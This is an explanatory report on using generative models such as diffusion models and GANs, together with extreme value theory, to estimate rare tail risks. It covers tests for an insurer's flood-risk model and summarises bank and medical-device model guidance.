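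Cherkaoui and colleagues ask whether the noise in a diffusion model should match the tail of the data. They compare a Gaussian model with DLPM, a diffusion model with heavy-tailed noise, and split the error of each into two parts. Initialisation error occurs because sampling starts from pure noise, while real data leave a trace even after a long noising process. Training error occurs because the network learns to remove noise from a finite dataset. For a noising process of length *T*, their upper bounds have the form

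$$\text{Gaussian: }\ \frac{1}{\sqrt T}+E_1\qquad\qquad \text{DLPM: }\ e^{-cT}+T\,E_2$$

up to constant factors. Here *E*₁ and *E*₂ depend on the training data and the network, and *c* is a positive constant. Making the process four times as long halves the Gaussian model's initialisation error but quadruples the bound on DLPM's training error. DLPM's initialisation error shrinks quickly because its noising process also scales down the data, not because the noise is heavy-tailed. The two bounds rest on different assumptions, so they don't prove that either model is better.

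Cherkaoui and colleagues tested two heavy-tailed models, DLPM and t-EDM, on two simulated heavy-tailed distributions with 150 dimensions, rainfall data from two regions and wildfire sizes. t-EDM uses noise from a t distribution. For each model, they also ran a control in which the network always output zero, so the samples reflected only the noise and the sampling procedure. On the simulated data, the tail of the trained t-EDM hardly differed from that of its control. A heavy-tailed model can therefore appear to have a good tail without having learned it from the data.

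On the same simulated data, Gaussian models did about as well as the heavy-tailed ones up to the 1% level and better at the 0.01% level. Heavy-tailed noise helped more with wildfire sizes, which have only one dimension, and both heavy-tailed models clearly improved on their controls there with the same number of training examples as in the simulations (25,000). DLPM also reproduced the tail well in one of the rainfall datasets. Part of the difficulty may therefore be learning many dimensions from limited data. Cherkaoui and colleagues trained each final model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

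Some researchers have also proposed heavy-tailed noise to generate rare categories more often. In a test on images with unequal category sizes, a Gaussian diffusion model generated recognisable images from rare categories at 56% of the correct rate, compared with 11% and 6% for two heavy-tailed models, DLPM and t-EDM. Heavier-tailed noise does not solve the problem of generating rare categories, which is different from the problem of generating extreme values.

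### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory supplies a formula for the part of the tail beyond the data. For most common distributions, losses above a high threshold *u* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr(L>x\mid L>u)\approx\left(1+\gamma\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

The scale σ measures how far losses typically exceed the threshold, and the shape γ determines how heavy the tail is. If γ is positive, the tail follows a power law with tail index 1/γ. If γ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if γ is negative, losses have an upper limit.

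Let *pᵤ* be the fraction of losses above *u*. Inverting the formula gives VaR at any smaller probability α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\gamma}-1\right]$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recorded losses exceed 10 million and σ is 5 million. The table shows how the estimates, in millions, change with γ.

| γ | Tail index | 1% VaR | 0.1% VaR | 0.01% VaR | 0.1% ES |
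|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 24.6 | 47.8 | 84.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 26.6 | 59.7 | 125.7 | 88.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 28.9 | 76.4 | 195.6 | 128.9 |

Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the 1% VaR by 17% but more than doubles the 0.01% VaR. With 100 losses above the threshold and a true γ of 0.3, the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate is about 0.13, so the data can barely distinguish a γ of 0.2 from one of 0.4. A fit with a larger γ usually has a slightly smaller σ, which offsets a little of the difference in VaR. Lowering the threshold would provide more data, but the generalised Pareto distribution might then fit less well.

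The formula assumes that the future tail will be like the past one. If losses above 10 million become twice as common and nothing else changes, the 0.1% VaR for γ = 0.3 rises from 59.7 to 75.0 million. Recent data can reveal such a change fairly quickly, because 100 new losses would include about 20 above the threshold instead of 10, but a change in γ takes much longer to detect.

### Learning the direction of an extreme

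A model of several losses must also capture which of them become large together. One approach splits each observation into a size and a direction. If two towns have losses of 3 and 4, the size is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). For many heavy-tailed distributions, size and direction become nearly independent once the size exceeds a high threshold. A generative model can then learn directions from moderately extreme events and combine them with sizes far larger than any in the data.

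Engelke and colleagues describe a preparatory step that many of these methods share. It converts every variable to the same standard distribution, so that the variable with the largest or heaviest-tailed values does not alone determine the size of an observation. After generating samples, the method converts them back with a model of each variable that can extrapolate.

Gupta and Deo apply the split without this conversion in a method called SS-GEN:

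1. Keep only the observations whose size exceeds a threshold *t*.
2. Estimate the tail index *s* from their sizes.
3. Train an ordinary GAN on their directions.
4. To generate an extreme event, draw a direction from the GAN and a size from a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a size above *r* is (*t*/*r*)ˢ. Then multiply the two.

The Pareto distribution in the last step is a generalised Pareto distribution with γ = 1/*s* and σ = *t*/*s*. The GAN only has to learn directions, which are bounded, so the Lipschitz limit no longer restricts the size of the losses. Unlike semi-discrete optimal transport, SS-GEN can also generate losses beyond the observed ones.

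Gupta and Deo tested SS-GEN on simulated ten-dimensional heavy-tailed data, using 1,000 observations, of which 100 exceeded the threshold. The median ES estimate was too high by 3% at the 5% level, 6% at the 1% level and 17% at the 0.1% level. At the 0.1% level, the true value was 18.7, and 95% of the estimates fell between 12.8 and 37.3. They trained the GAN only once, so this range leaves out the variation between training runs, which was large in the American rainfall comparison.

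They also tested joint extremes by examining one portfolio's losses when another, overlapping portfolio lost more than its 1% VaR. The largest gap between the generated and true cumulative probabilities averaged 6 percentage points. The gap was 15 points for a fitted multivariate t distribution and 27 points for a fresh sample of 1,000 observations from the true distribution, only about ten of which met the condition. For joint extremes this rare, a model with a good assumption about the tail can be more accurate than a small sample of real data.

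The choice of threshold matters more when there are more variables. In a preliminary test with 20 variables, using the largest 20% of observations instead of the largest 10% reduced the error in the 5% ES from 23% to 7%, because the GAN had twice as many directions to learn from.

SS-GEN can fail if the cause of extreme events changes with their size. For example, if snowmelt causes moderate floods but hurricanes cause the worst ones, directions learned from moderate floods will put the worst floods in the wrong places. A climate shift that makes hurricanes more common would cause the same problem.

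The independence of size and direction is also less useful if the most extreme losses tend to occur one at a time. As the threshold rises, nearly every direction then points along a single variable, which provides no information about how often two fairly large losses coincide. Other methods address this by letting the distribution of sizes depend on the direction. Gupta and Deo do so for light-tailed data, but they tested only the heavy-tailed version of their method, and their guarantee for light tails covers only the logarithm of a probability. A 10% error in the logarithm could turn an estimate of one in a million into four in a million.

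### Training on the risk measure itself

Another remedy is to change the training objective. Tail-GAN applies a fixed set of trading strategies to its generated prices and trains the generator to get the VaR and ES of the resulting profits and losses right. Extreme losses then have a large influence on training, and nobody has to specify a tail index. However, the VaR and ES estimates may be wrong for strategies outside the set.

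Asadi and Li designed generative adversarial regression to reduce this risk. Throughout training, a second network searches for the trading strategy on which the generator's VaR and ES estimates score worst, and the generator then adjusts to improve them. The method fixes the total size of the second network's positions so that it can't simply make very large bets.

They compared adversarial training with training on two fixed kinds of strategy, using the joint score for VaR and ES, where lower is better. With their most capable generator, the two procedures scored almost the same on the familiar strategies, at −3.921 and −3.929. On worst-case strategies, adversarial training scored −3.888 and fixed training −3.558. With a simpler generator, both versions scored about −3.92 on the familiar strategies, but on worst-case strategies adversarial training scored −3.781 and fixed training −1.349.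 A good score on the strategies used in training is therefore weak evidence that the model will perform well on a new strategy.

In adversarial training, the second network changes the trading strategy, whereas the worst case in an ambiguity set changes the price distribution. Adversarial training therefore protects a bank against changes in how it trades, but not against changes in the market.

Even for a single portfolio, a model can match VaR and ES and still be wrong about the tail. The ten losses in the first section had a 20% VaR of 8 million and a 20% ES of 21 million. A model that replaced the two largest losses, 30 million and 12 million, with two losses of 21 million would give the same VaR and ES, but it would estimate the probability of a loss above 25 million as zero instead of 10%.

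Gamage and colleagues address this by combining a penalty on ES with a measure of the difference between the whole distributions:

$$\mathcal F(M)=D(M,P)+\lambda\,\big[\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(M)-\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(P)\big]^2$$

Here *D* is a modified KL divergence that remains finite for samples, λ weights the penalty, and ES refers to the size of each observation. Infinitely many distributions have the same ES as *P*, but only *P* also makes *D* zero. The method leaves the generative model unchanged and gradually moves its samples to reduce the combined objective.

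Gamage and colleagues tested a method that adjusts a model's samples to fit the data. They applied it to seven models, most of them designed for heavy tails, on four datasets. The error in the tail fell by a factor of 9.8 on average and rose in only one of the 28 cases. However, for the river data, the method fitted the samples to all 7,305 days of the record, and the test compared them with the same days. An exact copy of the record would have had no error, so the result doesn't show that the method improves estimates of future flood risk.

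The penalty also depends on very little data, because α was set so that ES covered only about the three largest observations. Gamage and colleagues prove that the error in estimating this ES does not grow with the number of dimensions, but their bound is proportional to 1/α. In the experiments, α is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, so the bound gets worse as the dataset grows. One simulated dataset follows a Cauchy distribution, for which the true ES is infinite, so the penalty can only match the finite ES of the sample.

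### Pooling samples from different stages of training

Because rare events have little influence on training, the tail of a model's distribution can keep fluctuating after the bulk has settled. Diachronic Sample Integration (DSI), the pooling procedure that Zhao and colleagues tested on share prices, samples from several saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, instead of only the final one. It draws an equal number of samples from each and computes VaR and ES from the combined set. DSI requires no further training and no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it assumes that the checkpoints' errors partly cancel out.

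Zhao and colleagues split the expected squared error of the ES estimate into three parts:

$$\text{error}^2\approx\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left(b^2+\frac{v}{K_{\text{eff}}}\right)+\text{sampling variance}$$

The persistent bias *b* is common to all the checkpoints, and *v* is the variance of the fluctuations from one checkpoint to another. Dividing by α² converts these errors in the tail into errors in ES. The last term comes from drawing a limited number of samples. *K*_eff is the effective number of independent checkpoints. If every pair of *K* checkpoints has errors with a correlation of *c*, it equals

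$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)c}$$

Suppose that an ES estimate has a bias of 3%, a fluctuation of 6% between checkpoints and a sampling error of 3%. With one checkpoint, the typical total error is √(9 + 36 + 9) = 7.3%. Pooling 20 independent checkpoints reduces it to 4.4%. If the checkpoints' fluctuations have a correlation of 0.3, however, the 20 are equivalent to only about three independent checkpoints, and the error is 5.5%. The bias of 3% would remain even with unlimited checkpoints and samples.

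In the tests, the diffusion model's 20 checkpoints were equivalent to about 19 independent ones, while Tail-GAN's were equivalent to about three. This explains why pooling helped the diffusion model much more. On simulated prices, pooling reduced the diffusion model's average error from 7.7% to 3.7% and the standard deviation between training runs from 2.5 to 0.12 percentage points. The total number of samples was 1,000 with and without pooling, so the improvement did not come from drawing more samples.

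The pooled estimates also passed more backtests. On simulated data, the Kupiec test rejected the single diffusion model's VaR in 54% of cases and the pooled version's in 20%. It rejected estimates based on the true distribution in 16% of cases and estimates taken directly from past profits and losses in 17%. Pooling thus removed most of the excess rejections caused by an unstable tail, but it still did no better than using past data without a generative model.

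The gains levelled off at around 50 checkpoints. Spacing the checkpoints further apart helped when there were only a few, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar errors.

Pooling barely helped the Wasserstein GAN because averaging cannot remove an error that all the checkpoints share. They also share the error from a distribution shift, so close agreement between them is not evidence that the estimate is still valid.

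### Steering a physical simulator towards rare events

Climate researchers can avoid relying on a generative model's tail by using the model only to guide a physical simulator. Simulators are slow, so waiting for one to produce a very rare event takes a lot of computing time, while emulators are fast but less reliable in the tail. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (Wu, 2026) describes an emulator of the atmosphere and ocean that is about 40 times faster than the original climate model and needs one graphics processor instead of thousands of processor cores. It closely reproduces the model's long-term behaviour but reproduces the rarest and most extreme rainfall less accurately.

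Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, combined an emulator with PlaSim, a simplified physical climate model. Their method, AI+RES, estimates the probability of extreme week-long heatwaves in early August:

1. Start 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July from slightly different conditions.
2. Once the simulations have diverged, use the emulator every five days to make 100 quick forecasts of the August temperature from each of them.
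3. Copy the simulations with the hottest average forecasts and stop some of the others, keeping the total at 400. Small random changes make the copies diverge.
4. Give each final simulation a weight that corrects for the selection.

Suppose that 40 of the 400 final simulations contain a heatwave above some limit, and that each of those 40 has a weight of 1/100. The estimated probability is 40 × (1/100)/400, or 1 in 1,000. This method is a form of importance sampling, which is also used to estimate the probability of rare harmful outputs from language models.

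The emulator is used only to choose which simulations to copy, and PlaSim generates all the weather, so a poor emulator makes the estimated probability more variable but does not bias it. Lancelin and colleagues also ran the emulator on its own 50,000 times. These runs gave the wrong frequencies even for heatwaves expected once in ten years, but the emulator's forecasts ranked the PlaSim simulations well enough to guide the sampling.

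One test compared AI+RES with 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations for France and the American Midwest. With 400 simulations, AI+RES accurately estimated heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to 400 ordinary simulations gave ranges that included the correct values, but for events expected once in 10,000 years, these ranges were up to four times as wide as those from AI+RES.

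For heatwaves that rare, AI+RES produced examples more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation in both regions. In the Midwest, it also reduced the computation needed to estimate their probability to a given precision by a factor of more than 100. In France, that reduction peaked at a factor of 25 for events expected once in 2,500 years and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues attribute this decline mostly to sampling error.

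Copying the simulations with the hottest forecasts gives more reliable tail estimates than copying those that are hottest now, as an older version of the method does. The older version's estimates levelled off for events rarer than about once in 100 years, wrongly suggesting an upper limit on the heat. Both versions are unbiased in theory, but 400 simulations were too few for the older one to find how the most extreme heatwaves develop, because today's temperature poorly predicts the temperature weeks later.

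AI+RES estimates how often PlaSim produces a heatwave, so any difference between PlaSim and the real atmosphere carries over into the estimate. The tests also used an unchanging climate. Lancelin and colleagues suggest applying the method to more detailed models under different climate scenarios. The simulator could then represent warming that is absent from historical data, though an emulator trained on the old climate might guide it less efficiently.

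## How should a generative model be tested before its risk estimates are used?

A generative model should be tested for the specific decision its estimate will inform, because a model with a good average score can still be badly wrong about rare, extreme outcomes. For example, a hypothetical insurer covers homes along one river and has 60 years of daily rainfall records. It trains a diffusion model on these records to generate artificial years of rain. A flood model and a damage model then turn each year of rain into claims on the homes insured today. None of the 60 real years would have caused claims above €100 million, but 400 of 100,000 artificial years do. The plug-in estimate of the yearly probability is therefore 0.4%, or once in 250 years.

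### Write down the decision first

The insurer has to decide whether to buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against yearly flood losses above €100 million. Before testing anything, it writes down:

- The decision. It will go without reinsurance for the next three years only if the probability of such a loss is at most 1% a year.
- The risk measure, here an exceedance probability. To decide how much cover to buy, it would also need expected shortfall.
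- The tolerable error. The true probability may be up to twice the estimate, so the estimate has to be 0.5% or lower. No retrained version of the model may give more than 1%.
- The plausible shifts, which are heavier rain, more homes on the flood plain, higher repair costs and storms that flood several tributaries at once.

Anyone who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the model look good. The list also shows which shifts require a generative model. Homes and repair costs enter only the damage model, so the insurer can change those numbers and recompute the claims. Changes in rainfall are harder, because the diffusion model has to represent them.

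### Compare the model with simple baselines

Resampling the recorded years is the simplest baseline, and most neural generators of share returns failed to beat it. Resampling works for losses that happen every few years, but not for one expected once in 200 years. About 74% of 60-year records contain no such loss, so they give an estimated annual probability of zero. The rest give an estimate of at least 1.7%, more than three times the true value of 0.5%.

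The second baseline is an extreme value model fitted to the largest recorded losses. Suppose it gives 0.8%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 3%. If the diffusion model's estimate seems far more precise after training on the same 60 years of data, the insurer should find out where the extra information came from. It may come from an unexamined assumption built into the network.

Suppose the third baseline, a physical simulator of weather and rivers, gives a risk of 0.7%. The simulator depends less on the few extremes in the record, but it has its own errors.

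### Start with synthetic data

The insurer should test first on synthetic data, because it knows the right answer there. It writes a program that generates yearly weather and losses, with a 0.5% chance each year that losses exceed €100 million. It draws 100 records of 60 years each, trains the model separately on each record and compares the 100 estimates with 0.5%. The distribution never shifts, so all the error comes from the fit, the short record and the limited number of samples drawn from the model. If nearly all the estimates are too low, this suggests that the model's tail is too light. A scatter from 0.05% to 5% suggests that 60 years are too few or that training is unstable.

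The program should produce several kinds of tail. If the losses follow a generalised Pareto distribution, the extreme value baseline has an unfair advantage. One version should therefore mix snowmelt floods with storm floods, so that moderate losses are poor predictors of the worst ones.

With enough generated data, any statistical test will detect some difference from the truth. Diefenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how large the errors are and where they occur. One method trains a classifier to tell real data from generated data, using the same kind of classifier that supplies weights for a known shift. The model generates too few points in regions where the classifier gives high odds that a point is real.

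The classifier used to tell real data from generated data also needs to be checked. Weighting each generated sample by the classifier's odds that it is real should make the generated data match the real data. If it doesn't, the classifier is unreliable. Without this check, a failure to tell the two apart could be because the model is good or because the classifier is bad. Using synthetic data in place of real data helps here because the program that produces them can supply as many extremes as the classifier needs.

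### Move to later years and other rivers

Next, the insurer trains the model on the first 40 years and tests it on the last 20. This test can check estimates for losses expected every two to five years, and it may reveal that the climate has already changed. It can't check the 0.4% estimate for losses above €100 million, because at that annual probability the insurer should expect only 0.08 such losses in 20 years.

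Records from other rivers provide more extreme floods. Sixty years of records from each of thirty rivers give 1,800 river-years, which should contain about seven floods of the size expected locally once in 250 years. But one storm can flood several rivers. If the yearly outcomes of any two rivers have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,800 river-years contain about as much information as 460 independent ones.

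Data from the test rivers must not be used to tune the model. Singh and colleagues used data from one of their training regions, not the test region, to select models and decide when to stop training.

What a failure on another river means depends on where the insurer will use the model. Azizmalayeri and colleagues make this distinction for medical models. If a model will serve just its original population, a new dataset is only a way to probe it. They first reweight the new patients to resemble the original ones. If performance is still poor, the cause is probably a fault in the model or a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, rather than the mix of patients. They then plot performance against how much each patient differs from the original data. If performance drops sharply as the difference grows, the model is safe only if someone flags unfamiliar patients.

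If the model will be used on the new population, its results for unfamiliar patients count in full. The same would apply to the insurer if it planned to sell policies along the other rivers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also advise that the network that measures unfamiliarity be trained on data the prediction model did not use.

### Withhold the extremes

The experiment that removed strong cyclones from a weather model's training data suggests a general test. Evaluators can remove every event above some severity, train the model on the rest, and test it on the removed events. They can then train a control model after removing the same amount of data at random. If only the first model fails, the missing extremes caused the failure, rather than the smaller dataset.

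Testing a model on extreme events withheld from its training data can mislead when the model estimates frequencies. If an insurer removes the three worst flood years from a 60-year record, the other 57 come from a distribution with fewer large floods. A model that learns that distribution accurately should give large floods a low probability, so a low estimate does not prove that the model is faulty.

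A fairer test is to start the model from the conditions at the beginning of a storm that was removed from the training data, and count how often it generates at least as much rain as fell. If the model never does so in 1,000 attempts and the control does so 50 times, the model cannot extrapolate from those conditions. This test requires a model that accepts starting conditions, as the cyclone model did.

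Another option is to keep the years with losses above the limit in the data, but record only that their losses exceeded it. This preserves the frequency of large losses, so the model has to extrapolate only their severity. Extreme value models can be fitted to such data directly, but most neural generators would need a different training objective.

A test should require the model to extrapolate about as far as it will in use. Estimating a once-in-250-year loss from 60 years of data means extrapolating to events about four times as rare as the record can show. A comparable test withholds all losses above the once-in-15-year level and has the model estimate the once-in-60-year level.

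### Increase each shift in steps

Nobody has data from the future, so the insurer uses the physical simulator to generate a substitute. The insurer trains the model on simulated data for today's climate, then makes the simulated floods worse in steps and compares the model's estimate with the simulator's frequency at each step.

The table assumes that losses have a power-law tail with an index of 3, so multiplying every loss by *s* multiplies the exceedance probability by *s*³. The last two columns give the true probability divided by the estimate. The insurer's model ignores the shift. The alternative model takes temperature as an input and captures half of the increase in losses.

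| Increase in every loss | True probability | Error, insurer's model | Error, alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.53% | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 20% | 0.69% | 1.73 | 1.30 |
| 30% | 0.88% | 2.20 | 1.44 |
| 40% | 1.10% | 2.74 | 1.59 |

The insurer's model has an average error of 1.8, within the limit of 2, but its error exceeds the limit once losses rise by more than 26%. The average does not show this, and a test without a shift would not distinguish the two models. If the tail were lighter, with an index of 6, the error would reach the limit when losses rose by only 12%.

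Each step needs enough simulated years. If the annual probability of a large loss is 0.4%, 10,000 simulated years contain about 40 large losses. The standard error is then 16% of the estimate, which is small enough to detect a twofold error.

Shifts also need testing in combination. If heavier rain and higher repair costs each raise losses by 20%, neither breaks the limit alone, but together they raise losses by 44% and triple the probability.

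### Repeat the work with different choices

The insurer now trains its model ten times with different random seeds. The ten estimates are 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.4%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.8% and 1.1%. The original estimate of 0.4% had a narrow 95% interval of 0.36% to 0.44%, because the insurer had considered only the error from drawing 100,000 years from one model.

Each source of variation reveals a different weakness:

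| What changes | What the spread reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from one model | Too few samples | A badly fitted model |
| Random seed | A tail that depends on chance in training | Errors that all versions share |
| Checkpoint | A tail that has not settled | Errors that persist through training |
| Resampled training data | A record that is too short | Events absent from the record |
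| Data-cleaning rule | Dependence on the analyst's choices | Faults in the raw data |
| Reference dataset | Uncertainty about what really happened | Errors common to both datasets |

Diefenbacher and colleagues warn that these retrained versions will not reliably reveal a poor choice of architecture. Comparing the model with the baselines is a better way to find one. The measured distance between a model's distribution and the real one is also uncertain, and *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* (2025) says current evaluations neglect this uncertainty.

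The random seed used in training can affect a model's estimates even for moderately rare events. In Singh and colleagues' rainfall test, repeated samples from one trained model diverged mainly above about 150 mm a day, while models trained with different seeds differed at lower thresholds too.

Data-cleaning rules can change the estimated frequency of extreme events. Singh and colleagues excluded days on which less than 1% of the map was wet, which removed 13.8% of days in the Central Plains and 3.4% in the Northeast. Excluding them made training more stable. But an insurer who treated 365 of the remaining days as a year would overstate the yearly frequency of extreme rain by about 16% in the Central Plains and 4% in the Northeast, assuming that the excluded days contained no extremes.

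### How many clean trials are enough?

If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 10⁻⁴ therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no events. One event raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000.

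The insurer's 60 years without a €100 million loss give an upper bound of 4.9% on the annual probability of such a loss. The insurer would need 299 such years to lower the bound to 1%, so its own record can't show that going without reinsurance is safe.

If 30,000 artificial years contain no loss above €500 million, the model's annual probability of such a loss is probably below 10⁻⁴, but the real probability for the river may be higher, so artificial years cannot replace missing observations. For a language model's own outputs, 30,000 responses without a failure do bound the failure rate on the kind of prompts tested, as long as the grader is accurate.

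The bound does not apply to a different mix of cases. Suppose 1% of the 30,000 trials were of a risky kind. The test contains only 300 risky cases, so the bound on their failure rate is 1%. If risky cases make up 20% of use after release, the overall failure rate could be 0.2%, twenty times the limit.

A strict test will also reject many acceptable systems. A system whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an event, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. Developers whose system fails may be tempted to make a small change and test again. If the true rate stays at 10⁻⁴, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, and ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one pass. The plan should therefore fix the number of attempts as well as the number of trials.

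Diefenbacher and colleagues describe a way to estimate how many real observations a model's output is worth. It measures the gap between the generated data and the training data with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. It then finds the size of a fresh real sample that would be expected to show the same gap from the training data. For 60 training years, the expected gap is 0.123 with 300 fresh years and 0.112 with an unlimited number. These values are too close to show reliably whether the generated years are worth 300 real ones or many more. The statistic is also insensitive to errors in the tail.

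### Accept, refuse and monitor

The insurer expects losses to grow by at most 15% over the three years. With 15% growth, its model's error would be 1.5, which is within the limit. The ten seeds give an average estimate of 0.5%, which just passes. But one seed gives 1.1%, and the rule is that no version may exceed 1%. The two baselines that can estimate a loss this rare give 0.7% and 0.8%, also too high for the insurer to go without cover. The insurer therefore rejects the model's estimate and buys the reinsurance.

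If a model fails on withheld extremes, the insurer should not use it to estimate events beyond the training data. The insurer may still use it for losses expected once every five years, if the tests contained enough of them and the model did at least as well as resampling. The insurer should also rule out any use that involves a plausible shift it has not tested.

An accepted model needs monitoring, but the rare event itself happens too seldom to reveal a change in risk in time. If its annual probability doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%, it would typically take about 1,900 years of observations to establish the change at odds of 20 to 1. Detecting a doubling would still take about 29 years for a loss expected in one year out of five.

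The insurer should track what it can measure quickly, such as repair costs, the number of insured homes and heavy rain at many gauges. The error curve helps set the limits for acting on changes in these measures. If the changes imply that losses have risen by 15%, the insurer reruns the tests, and at 25% it stops using the old estimate. The approval should also expire after three years, and a retrained model should pass the tests again because the tail of its distribution may have changed.

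### Official guidance for banks and medical devices

Guidance for banks covers many of the same steps, although it does not apply to this insurer. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other American regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends stating a model's purpose clearly, testing the model on data from other periods, comparing its results with other models and with real outcomes, and monitoring it as markets and customers change. It also recommends that independent experts review the model and that banks assess errors that could affect several models at once because the models share data or assumptions.

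The guidance's sections on testing and validation are much less specific than the insurer's plan. They don't specify a number of trials or seeds, and they don't mention withholding extremes. The guidance is not binding, but regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI without defining the term. The guidance still covers traditional statistical models, even if a bank uses them to generate artificial returns. It is less clear whether it covers a diffusion model trained on the same data.

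The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed generative AI in November. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a framework for bank examiners that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests basing the strength of controls on the consequences of failure instead of how technically sophisticated the system is. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

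Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. It adds that the framework sets no enforceable standards for banks.

In Britain, the main document is the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). It applies to firms permitted to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it has been in force since May 2024, and the regulator has added no rules specific to AI. Under the PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), these firms now also use the principles to assess how they manage the risk of their stress-test models.

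Some of the guidance for clinical prediction models sold as medical devices in the United States is still in draft. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that in January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. The FDA plans a final version, according to both MedTech Dive and an FDA agenda. MedTech Dive adds that developers must train on data that reflect the population in which the device will be used.

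In August 2025, the FDA published its final guidance on planned changes to AI devices, which is also non-binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can agree on a plan for future changes with the agency, including the performance a changed device must achieve. Changes that follow the plan do not need a new application if the device remains safe and effective. The insurer's rule for retrained models is similar, except that no regulator has approved its tests.
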